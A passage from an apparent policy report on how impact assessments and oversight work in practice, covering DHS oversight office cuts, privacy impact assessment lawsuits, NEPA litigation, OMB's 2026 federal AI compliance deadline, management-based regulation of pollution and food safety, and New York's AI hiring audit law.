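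A government can also remove its reviewers. On March 21, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security told nearly all the staff of three internal oversight offices that it was eliminating their jobs. Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan (2026), in *Denouncing Into the Void*, give these staff numbers, which include contractors:

| Office | Before the cuts | December 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | 147 | About 30 | 80% |
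| Immigration Detention Ombudsman | 118 | 5 | 96% |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman | 40 | 2 | 95% |

Even the figure of about 30 makes the civil rights office look larger than it was. In December 2025, it had two full-time employees besides its chief and deputy, and contractors did the rest of the work.

These offices mostly handled complaints, and the detention ombudsman also inspected detention centers, so we can learn from the cuts how secure internal reviewers are, but little about the quality of impact assessments. The civil rights office could recommend changes but couldn't make the department adopt them. But a department spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement" and often acted as "internal adversaries". If that was the real reason for the cuts, the offices had more influence than their formal powers suggest.

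They had not been especially effective before. The civil rights office told advocates that it did not investigate 70 percent of complaints and instead kept them in a database to look for patterns. The Kino Border Initiative, a migrant aid group that helped produce the report, sent the office 72 complaints between 2020 and 2022. The office put 28 in the database and stopped communicating with the group about another 28.

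After the cuts, the detention ombudsman received 280 complaints in nine months, compared with 12,664 in fiscal 2023. Ronald Sartini, who helped run the offices as an official, said the main reason was that caseworkers no longer visited detention centers. The figures support this explanation. In fiscal 2023 only 282 complaints came through the office's website, which later became the only way to file one. People were therefore using the website slightly more often after the cuts, and the total fell because they had lost the other ways to file. As of February 2026 the civil rights office had issued no recommendation memos since the cuts.

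Isacson and colleagues work for groups that opposed the cuts and had relied on these offices, but many of their numbers come from the department's own testimony and court filings. Sartini said the remaining staff were sufficient and cited 22 completed inspections. Lawyers for former employees said the office had announced all of those visits in advance and sent one or two people, without the medical experts who used to take part.

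A power to refuse would not have protected the offices, and might have made them a more attractive target. The same department later removed privacy officials who objected to orders they considered illegal. To guard against this, the GDPR requires governments to give data protection authorities enough staff and money, and limits the grounds for dismissing their members. These rules are useful only if somebody can enforce them against the government.

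Congress established the Homeland Security offices in law, so the department can't legally abolish them, and administration officials told a federal court that they weren't trying to. But when Congress created the civil rights officer's position in 2002, it didn't specify a staff or a budget. Former employees say the remaining staff can't carry out the offices' legal duties. A lawsuit to reverse the cuts was still pending in March 2026.

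## Courts, stop-use orders and other sanctions

Agencies can cut the jobs of their internal reviewers, so privacy groups and federal employees have gone to court over missing privacy impact assessments (PIAs). They have lost the leading cases. Opponents of dams, pipelines and highways have had stronger legal grounds under NEPA, at least until the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies. Federal AI now also faces a sanction that doesn't require a court, because OMB told agencies to meet its requirements for high-impact AI by April 3, 2026, or stop using the AI.

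### The census citizenship question

Section 208 does not provide for lawsuits, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets people harmed by unlawful agency action ask a court to set it aside.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. The Census Bureau already had PIAs for the computer systems that would handle the answers. EPIC objected to five of them. Three did not mention citizenship, and the other two listed it once, without analysis. EPIC sued that November, arguing that the bureau should have assessed the question before Ross decided to ask it. EPIC's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* reprints the two rulings that followed.

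The bureau agreed that it had to write a PIA covering citizenship, but disputed when it was due. The statute requires one before "initiating a new collection of information". In February 2019 Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal district court in Washington ruled that a collection begins when the agency first asks somebody for the information. For the census, that meant the mailing of questionnaires in January 2020, nearly two years after Ross decided to add the question.

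EPIC warned that a PIA written so late could be a rubber stamp. Friedrich answered that section 208 is meant to ensure that agencies protect the data they collect, not to discourage them from collecting it. Even a late PIA would tell people how the bureau would use and secure their answers.

This is a fair reading of the word "initiating", but it means a PIA may have no influence on what an agency asks. The benefits office could settle every question on its application form, print the forms, and write the PIA the day before it mails them. The ruling does not affect the separate duty to assess new technology before developing or buying it, so a new database still needs an early PIA. But if an agency adds a sensitive question that feeds an existing database, the PIA can wait until the agency is about to ask it.

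In June 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether Friedrich was right about timing. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. EPIC argued that its members would lose privacy if the bureau collected their answers without a PIA. The judges replied that federal law already bars the bureau from disclosing individual answers, and that a late PIA would not make the bureau more likely to break that law. EPIC also argued that its members were missing information the PIA would have given them. The judges replied that section 208 protects privacy by improving an agency's own decisions and gives the public no general right to information. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that agencies publish their PIAs where practicable.

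An earlier case had already narrowed EPIC's options. In 2017 EPIC sued a presidential commission that was collecting state voter records without a PIA. The D.C. Circuit held that section 208 protects individuals such as voters, and EPIC is not a voter. The court also found that an order halting the collection would make EPIC less likely to get a PIA, because the commission would no longer need to produce one.

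After these rulings, people have the best chance in court if their own data are at stake and they can show that the lack of a PIA makes a harmful disclosure likely. Few can show this before a leak, and a PIA is of little use to them afterward.

The government did drop the citizenship question in July 2019, but because of a different case. The Supreme Court had left in place a New York court's order blocking the question under the Administrative Procedure Act.

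Suits can still have an effect without a favorable ruling. EPIC credits its 2017 case with leading the voter commission to suspend its collection and later delete the data, and a 2018 case with blocking a Homeland Security system for monitoring journalists. If EPIC is right, these are among the better examples of the PIA duty changing what the government did. But this is the plaintiff's own account, and the voter commission had other troubles, including states that refused to cooperate. An agency that already doubts a program may prefer to drop it rather than defend it in court.

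### The 2025 email system

In late January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, began emailing nearly all federal employees from a single new address without first writing a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Two employees sued on January 27, and on February 4 they asked for an emergency order to keep the system off until OPM completed and published one. The next day OPM filed a PIA dated February 5. According to a later ruling in the case, published by FindLaw as *Doe v. Office of Personnel Management*, Judge Randolph Moss denied the request as moot because the employees had asked only that the system be kept off until there was a PIA.

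OPM's response to the lawsuit is a clear example of paper compliance. The agency produced a privacy impact assessment within nine days of the suit, for a system that was already running, and kept sending emails. Homeland Security officials had estimated that such an assessment took about six months, although a mailing list needs less analysis than a border database.

The plaintiffs tried again, adding five people who had government email addresses but worked outside the executive branch. They now argued that the PIA was inadequate and false, including in what it said about the data OPM collected and whether replying was voluntary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does v. Office of Personnel Management*. Moss dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of standing.

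The plaintiffs mainly feared that hackers would break into a hastily installed server. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, people who sue over a risk must show that the agency substantially increased it and that harm is now substantially probable. Moss found nothing in the complaint that met this test. He also faulted the plaintiffs for never identifying what the PIA had left out, so a complaint that did so might have gotten further in court.

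But Moss's comparison with environmental cases suggests that plaintiffs would struggle even with a good complaint. Someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam can cite the dam as the harm, without having to prove that a proper environmental impact statement (EIS) would have stopped it. For someone whose details are in a database, the harm is usually only a possible leak. The plaintiffs asked Moss to reconsider in February 2026, and the docket showed no decision by late June.

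Suits about how agencies share data have done better than suits about missing PIAs. In March 2026 another Washington judge let federal employees proceed with claims that OPM and the Treasury had illegally opened their records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026). Those claims rest on the Privacy Act, which limits who may see a person's records, so the employees could challenge the access itself. In July a Virginia court also refused to dismiss a related case, according to EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE's Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026). Neither ruling decided who was right.

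A missing PIA may turn out to be more useful as a defense, since a defendant doesn't have to prove standing. The Justice Department has sued for states' unredacted voter lists, which include dates of birth and partial Social Security numbers. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Justice Department lawsuit seeking California voter details* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case against California in January 2026 and said the demands violated privacy laws. In an appeal over a similar demand, EPIC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae The Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the department is violating the E-Government Act, which the department disputes.

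### What judges can do under NEPA

When Congress debated NEPA, nobody mentioned that judges might review environmental studies, according to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023). Judges did review them, and if an agency's study falls short, a court can order the agency not to go ahead until it fixes the defects.

That order can hold up a project worth billions of dollars, but the court does not decide whether the project is a good idea. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort that a developer wanted to build on national forest land in Washington State. The resort threatened a herd of mule deer, and opponents argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to reduce the harm before it could issue a permit. The Court held that the Forest Service had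 to study the danger to the deer and discuss ways to reduce it, but did not have to adopt any of them, because NEPA prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" agency action. After doing the study, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if that meant losing the whole herd.

Under *Robertson*, a judge checks whether an agency has considered the effects of its decision but leaves the decision to the agency. Much therefore depends on how closely the judge checks. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to check less closely. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had voided the railway's approval, partly because the federal Surface Transportation Board had not studied the effects of drilling and refining the additional oil. The Supreme Court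 reversed 8–0.

*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that, under the ruling, an agency need not study the effects of separate projects it doesn't control, such as oil wells at one end of a railway and refineries at the other. Judges must also give agencies substantial deference on how long and detailed an EIS should be, which effects it covers and which alternatives are feasible. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what it would carry.

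The majority also said that a flaw in an EIS need not void a project's approval unless there is reason to think a fuller study might have led the agency to reject the project. Opponents will often find that hard to show, for the same reason that researchers find it hard to show that an assessment changed a design.

The ruling also narrows the difference between NEPA and section 208. When Friedrich refused to treat the two laws alike in the census case, she relied partly on a regulation that required agencies to prepare an EIS early enough to contribute to the decision, and not to "rationalize or justify decisions already made". CEQ withdrew that regulation in 2025 along with the rest of its NEPA rules. Opponents of a project can still sue, and the ruling did not overturn the older requirement that agencies take a "hard look" at environmental effects. Kranz and Perls expect that agencies that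 respond to the ruling by cutting short reviews and public comment may face more lawsuits.

### Whether NEPA lawsuits were worth their cost

Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transportation and energy projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 percent of them before construction, and 89 percent of those cases included a NEPA claim. That makes about one project in four with a NEPA suit. The rates varied widely by type:

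| Type of project | Share sued over |
|---|---|
| Solar | Nearly two-thirds |
| Pipelines | 50% |
| Wind | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 31% |

Solar farms attracted more suits than oil and gas pipelines, so the figures are not evidence that opponents sue mainly over the most environmentally damaging projects. A solar farm can destroy desert habitat, so some of those suits may have been justified, but the right to sue is also useful to people who dislike a project for other reasons and can afford a lawyer.

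Bennon and Wilson cite three studies, including a review of 1,499 federal cases, that found a much lighter burden of litigation than they did. The findings are compatible because much of the earlier research covered agencies that manage forests and public land, where many decisions are small and few people object. Bennon and Wilson chose big infrastructure projects, so their 28 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary forest plans.

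The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) gives an average of 4.2 years between an agency publishing its environmental review and an appeals court resolving the case. People often quote this figure as the delay that a lawsuit causes, but some projects went ahead during that time, and others would have been waiting for money or other permits anyway. The average also leaves out suits that ended before reaching an appeals court. Agencies won about 80 percent of the appeals, so most cases did not end with a court finding that the agency had done anything wrong.

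There is much less evidence about the benefits. Bennon and Wilson think it "intuitively follows" that agencies which must study environmental effects will make somewhat less harmful decisions, but they did not measure this. Kranz and Perls write that the requirements that courts added have improved agencies' decisions in many cases, and have also frustrated developers, including some whose projects would help the environment. Neither work compares similar projects with and without a lawsuit.

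It is easier to show that impact statements got longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of them, and most were under 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Lawsuits contributed to this growth, but so did new regulations and other environmental laws, and 15 pages was probably too short for a highway study anyway. Still, an agency that expects a judge to check its statement for gaps has a good reason to include everything.

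The simple model can show why the threat of a lawsuit might change a design or might only lengthen the assessment. After purchase, leaving the design alone costs the organization 15 and changing it costs 40. Suppose a lawsuit would cost another 60 in delay, and opponents have a 60 percent chance of suing over the original design but only a 10 percent chance of suing over the improved one. Leaving the design alone now costs 15 + 36 = 51 on average, and changing it costs 40 + 6 = 46, so the organization changes it. A fixed penalty for a missing document could not cause this change, because it would be the same for either design.

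Now suppose the organization can spend 5 on a much longer EIS, which would lower the chance of a suit over the original design to 20 percent. Keeping the design then costs 15 + 5 + 12 = 32, so the organization lengthens the EIS instead of changing the project. Under *Robertson*, judges rule on the study rather than the choice, so a longer study is often a cheaper protection against lawsuits than a different design. Lawsuits are more likely to change a project when its opponents care about the outcome and would object however thorough the document was.

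### The April 2026 deadline for federal AI

The Office of Management and Budget's rules for federal AI include a more direct sanction. The office's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that doesn't comply with a set of minimum practices. The memorandum, issued on April 3, 2025, gave agencies 365 days to put these practices in place. An agency must test the system before deploying it and complete an AI impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also monitor the system for harm, train the people who use it, and give people a way to appeal.

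Several of these practices change more than an agency's paperwork. An agency that sets up an appeal process has changed how it treats people, even if it did so only to complete a form. Section 208 includes no equivalent practices.

The memorandum also lets agencies avoid its requirements in three ways. An agency can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. It can run the system as a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or interfere with critical operations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and each decision that a use is not high-impact. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends largely on OMB and the agencies.

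The results are in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies:

| Agency | Result by mid-April 2026 | Practice or label |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; moved 4 uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | Practice for the 4, unclear for the 90 |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Practice, if accurate |
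| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review | Unclear |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses | Practice for the pilot |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact | Label |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met all the requirements for another | Label |
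| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update | No visible change |

Veterans Affairs has the best record on this list. It had far more high-impact uses than the other agencies that posted updates, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it completed every field. The four uses it pulled back are the most concrete sign that the deadline changed anything. The 90 completed entries are harder to interpret, because the department may have added tests and appeal processes to meet the deadline, or it may have described what it was already doing.

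Labor's claim is hard to check because its earlier inventory did not identify which uses were high-impact. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA did not make clear whether it had removed AI tools from service or only from its list. State may have retired its pilot for reasons unrelated to the deadline, since pilots can be exempt.

An agency that reclassifies a use may be correcting a mistake rather than evading the requirements. The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety, so the original label may have been wrong. The same could be true of the records management system that the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified. But both agencies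 removed the requirements without having to change how anyone used the software.

Three other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported no high-impact uses. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the department had not classified as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers when they could reclassify a use or miss the deadline.

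Homeland Security, whose high-impact uses included Mobile Fortify, had been partly shut down for more than 50 days when the article appeared, which may explain some of its delay. But agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024.

### Homeland Security's revised inventory

Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had now filled in most of the risk sections. If the safeguards described there were missing in April, the department should have stopped using the tools until it had them, but the inventory doesn't make clear whether it did.

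Several of the changes were only to labels. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved its license plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the tool's risk entries, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE gave no explanation that would suggest it had scaled the tool back to a limited trial.

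The department justified another downgrade better, giving reasons that an outsider can at least dispute. It said that a visa database with face recognition works as an advanced search function, and that officers don't use its output as a principal basis for decisions. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process "not applicable", which is odd for a system that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned could leave someone unable to travel.

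Some entries corrected the public record without showing any change in use. ICE now listed its translation tool as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet deployed, so ICE had apparently been using it for about a year before saying so publicly. The Transportation Security Administration deleted its entry for AskTSA, a customer service assistant in use since December 2024, without saying whether it had switched the assistant off.

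The retirements are the best candidates for real changes. ICE retired two high-impact tools: Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to evade supervision while their cases continued, and an AI tool for screening job applicants' resumes, which it had introduced only in January. If ICE has stopped using them, people are no longer scored or screened by them, whatever the reason. But the timing is weak evidence that the deadline caused the retirements. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that Hurricane Score had not worked as ICE intended, and agencies often retire disappointing software.

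Stopping a system can also have drawbacks. Another high-impact tool on the retired list was one the Coast Guard had used since 2024 to find people in distress in the water.

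## What planning and assessment duties did to private companies

Most of the evidence so far comes from government agencies, but frontier AI developers are companies. FOIA doesn't require companies to release their records, and a costly safeguard cuts into their profits. State laws that made factories plan cuts in toxic chemicals seem to have reduced pollution, probably in part because a factory that wastes less solvent saves money by buying less of it. Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, so a similar law for AI may achieve less.

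### When a duty to plan is enough

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways to regulate a company. A government can specify equipment or methods, such as a filter on a smokestack. It can limit the result, such as the pounds of a chemical released, and let the company decide how to stay under the limit. Under management-based regulation, the government orders the company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but lets the company decide what the plan contains. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares such duties to the one that NEPA places on agencies.

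Management-based regulation makes the most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't easily measure results. Food safety meets both conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice processors work in identical facilities, and an inspector can't see bacteria.

Coglianese and Lazer model the company's choice in two stages. The company first decides whether to plan, at a cost of Cp. If it plans, it learns M, the net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to go ahead. E(M) is the net gain it expects before planning.

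| Is planning worth the cost to the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) > Cp | Yes, M > 0 | Nothing |
| No, E(M) < Cp | Yes, M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) > Cp | No, M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No, E(M) < Cp | No, M < 0 | Both |

In one of their examples, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the expected saving, E(M), is $100,000. If planning costs $150,000, the company won't plan voluntarily. If the law requires it to plan and it finds the saving, it will make the change even if it cares nothing about the harm and faces no outside penalty, because a change that saves money has a negative cost C in the simple model above.

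The calculation changes if the government also forces companies to make the changes they identify. Suppose there is a further 10 percent chance that planning reveals a change that helps only the public, and that the company would have to spend $2 million on it. E(M) is now 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, and the company is better off not planning. A government that makes companies carry out their plans therefore also has to make them plan, and check that they aren't hiding what they learn. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems probably require enforcing both planning and implementation.

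### Toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace them through the plant and evaluate ways to use less. A state-authorized planner must certify the resulting plan, but the factory doesn't have to carry it out, and the public can't read it. Even so, about 80 percent of the facilities in a 1997 survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. One small project was enough to count, however, and some factories would have made the changes anyway.

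Comparing states provides better evidence. In the early 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to plan reductions in toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined just over 31,000 plants and found that toxic releases fell more where these laws applied. Plants covered by the laws also did more source reduction, which means creating less pollution rather than treating it afterward.

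Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that an earlier version of the research found a difference of nearly 60,000 pounds between plants with a duty to plan and similar plants without one. The figure is hard to translate into harm avoided because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A few very large plants can also greatly affect an average in pounds.

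Still, Bennear measured pollution, whereas most research on PIAs has examined documents or asked officials for their opinions. If her result is right, a duty to plan can change what an organization does even when the law doesn't dictate the outcome.

The benefits of planning may fade as factories run out of cheap improvements. In a survey for TURI's *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark*, Massachusetts facilities said planning was most useful in the first two cycles, although most still sometimes found useful options later. The benefits they reported most often included financial savings, more attention from management, and better worker health and safety. The most common obstacles included cost, technical problems, and worries about product quality. These answers fit the theory that planning works best when it uncovers savings, though the facilities were judging their own efforts.

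### Other reasons pollution fell

Factories' reported toxic releases fell nationwide by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries. Massachusetts officials partly credited their law for an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states also did better than the national average, including states without a comparable law.

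Bennear's comparison group helps rule out national trends, but the effects of other differences between the 14 states and the rest are harder to rule out. A state that makes factories plan may also give them free technical advice, fine them more often or have voters who care more about pollution. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution prevention programs cut a factory's average annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. They counted programs such as technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, but not duties to plan. If the planning states also ran more of these programs, Bennear's result may include some of their effect.

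Another possible explanation is the Clean Air Act, which imposes technology standards on chemicals that make up about half of all reported toxic releases by weight. Researchers can try to exclude those chemicals, but Bui and Kapon found serious errors in the government's database, which correctly labeled only two of the 17 chemicals in one group that the act regulates. The refinery study also concluded that people had overestimated the effect of public reporting and underestimated the effect of ordinary pollution rules.

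Researchers disagree about the ordinary rules. In *Policy instruments for reducing toxic releases*, O'Toole, Yu and colleagues compared states while holding economic factors constant. They found that information programs, enforcement and direct regulation all helped, and that information seemed to matter most. But comparing whole states can't easily separate the effect of a good program from the effect of being the kind of state that would adopt one.

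Bennear's comparison could also err in the other direction, by understating the effect. Bui and Kapon found strong evidence that advice given to factories in one state spread through their industry to factories elsewhere. If lessons from planning spread in the same way, plants in states without planning laws also became cleaner, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

The planning laws probably reduced pollution, but it is less clear by how much, partly because the factories reported their own releases. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and penalties changed reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to harms that are hard to measure.

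### Where planning doesn't pay

A factory that loses solvent through a leaky valve pays for the lost solvent, and its neighbors breathe the fumes, so fixing the valve helps both. If the factory instead has to buy an expensive filter to protect the neighbors, planning can help it choose one but gives it no reason to spend the money. Many participants in the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarized believed that the largest environmental improvements require big investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that a duty to plan alone could produce either.

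Other research presented there had mixed results. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted formal environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those facilities reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without such systems, but there was no significant difference in other areas. Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary federal program for metal finishers. Participants had reduced their environmental impacts since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the program began in 1998.

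One participant at the conference suggested that whatever leads a company to adopt a management system could also lead it to pollute less without one, so the system itself may do little. A mandate reduces this problem for researchers because reluctant companies have to comply too. But the law then has to influence reluctant managers, and a company can write a plan without changing their minds.

Food safety regulation is one case where a government has tried to enforce both planning and action. Since the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required meat and poultry plants to identify hazards at each stage of processing, set a limit at each point where they can control a hazard, and record whether they stay within it. Plants must also correct the problem when they exceed a limit. The USDA doesn't approve the plans in advance.

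Compliance was poor at first. In 2000 and 2001, USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two had not completed their hazard analyses. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they were used to examining carcasses by sight and smell, and many lacked the expertise to judge a plan. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. FDA visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running.

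Salmonella in meat still became about 10 to 60 percent less common after the rule, depending on the product. Even incomplete plans may have made plants more careful. But USDA had also set limits on Salmonella and tested for it, so the improvement could have come from a rule about outcomes rather than from the planning. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

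The record on chemical accidents has a similar weakness. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the federal planning rule for worker safety dates from 1992 and the one for public safety from 1996. Part of the decline may therefore have come before companies had to plan.

Coglianese and Lazer also identify a problem with relying on a company's expertise. A company may be the only one able to spot an obscure hazard, in which case no one else would know if its plan left the hazard out. If the hazard would be expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to notice it, the company has an incentive to omit it.

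### Applying the approach to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI because AI tools are too varied, and change too quickly, for fixed technical rules. They would require companies to document what a system is for and how it might fail or cause harm, then monitor it and act on problems. This work is sometimes called an AI impact assessment. Regulators could demand to see the documents, and companies whose systems had already caused trouble might need approval for their plans.

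They suggest that outside review might have prevented the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but couldn't classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. A reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, but the right test is easy to name after an accident. Beforehand, the reviewer would have had to choose it from a long list of tests that might also have seemed sensible.

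Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's work and later research on foodborne illness as evidence that management-based regulation can reduce risk, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". The food plants suggest that an AI regulator would need inspectors who can tell whether a company's hazard analysis is complete, since even permanent access to the company is of limited use without that ability.

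The federal rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities, too many for officials to approve every plan. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator with enough expert staff could read each plan closely. Canada required fish processors to get their food safety plans approved in advance while the United States relied on later inspections, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to resources.

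How much AI companies would do unprompted to prevent a mistake depends on who it would harm. A developer whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers will lose business, so it has a reason to look for the problem. If a model helps someone attack a third party, the developer may lose little unless a court or regulator penalizes it or bad publicity hurts its business. A planning duty alone should work better against wrong answers than against such attacks.

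### New York's law on hiring software

Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it disproportionately recommended men. The company had trained it on past data in which men greatly outnumbered women. But employers often have little reason to look for such bias, because an applicant rejected by software may never learn why, and the employer can hire someone else.

Before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias and must post a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants about the tool. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice employers first decide for themselves whether their software meets that standard. An employer that decides its recruiters make the real choices can post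 nothing, and applicants then can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no software. Federal agencies had a similar way to avoid their duties when they reclassified their AI uses as not high-impact.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for catching violations, and in December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its work. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible noncompliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble catching employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

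DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That could raise the number of posted audits considerably. The gap between 17 and one suggests that a more careful check of the same companies would have found more, so the law's narrow scope was only part of the problem.

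Better enforcement still wouldn't guarantee better software, because the law sets no minimum score for a tool. An employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool, although the result might help an applicant who sues for discrimination. To learn whether the law changed hiring, researchers would need to compare the tools employers used, or the people they hired, before and after it took effect. Posted audits alone can't show this, especially if employers with the worst results are the least likely to post them.

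### How companies assess AI now

The effect of Europe's data protection impact assessments on companies' products is much harder to study than the effect of the toxics laws. American factories report their toxic releases to a public database every year, but European companies can keep their assessments private and rarely have reason to publish the product plans that preceded them. A regulator could ask for the plan and the assessment and compare them with the finished product. A company's unsupported claim that its assessment improved a design is no better evidence than the same claim from an agency.

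Many companies are now building AI assessments on top of their privacy work. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick 2024), a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, drew on workshops and interviews with more than 60 companies. The companies typically decide whether a system needs an assessment, gather information about it, weigh its risks and benefits, and then choose and test ways to manage the risks. The order varies, and companies increasingly assess the same system more than once as it develops. That should help with a common problem with agencies' PIAs, where an early assessment goes out of date.

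Companies told Berrick that they struggled to anticipate every risk, partly because people can use a general-purpose model in so many ways. They also often found it hard to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Some used one assessment for several "comparable" uses of AI, without a clear test of what counts as comparable. An organization can interpret the word very broadly, as Homeland Security did when it relied on an old PIA for Mobile Fortify.

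Berrick writes that an assessment can guide a company's decision whether to build or buy a product, but the report doesn't count the products that companies changed or dropped. The companies in it were probably better prepared than most, since many belonged to an organization devoted to privacy and had volunteered to discuss their practices. They spoke anonymously, which may have made them more candid about their difficulties.

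One of the most common difficulties for companies was getting information from the developers of the models they bought. Berrick recommends asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them and, where appropriate, considering a different supplier. A large customer that is willing to leave can give a developer a financial reason to cooperate. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model may never see how the developer trained it or what happened in early tests, so it can't make up for a poor assessment by the developer.

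## How safety cases work and when they became paperwork

A company can complete an impact assessment by listing serious risks and describing how it plans to reduce them. In a safety case, it also has to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough for the system to go into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Railways, the military and the offshore oil industry later adopted them.

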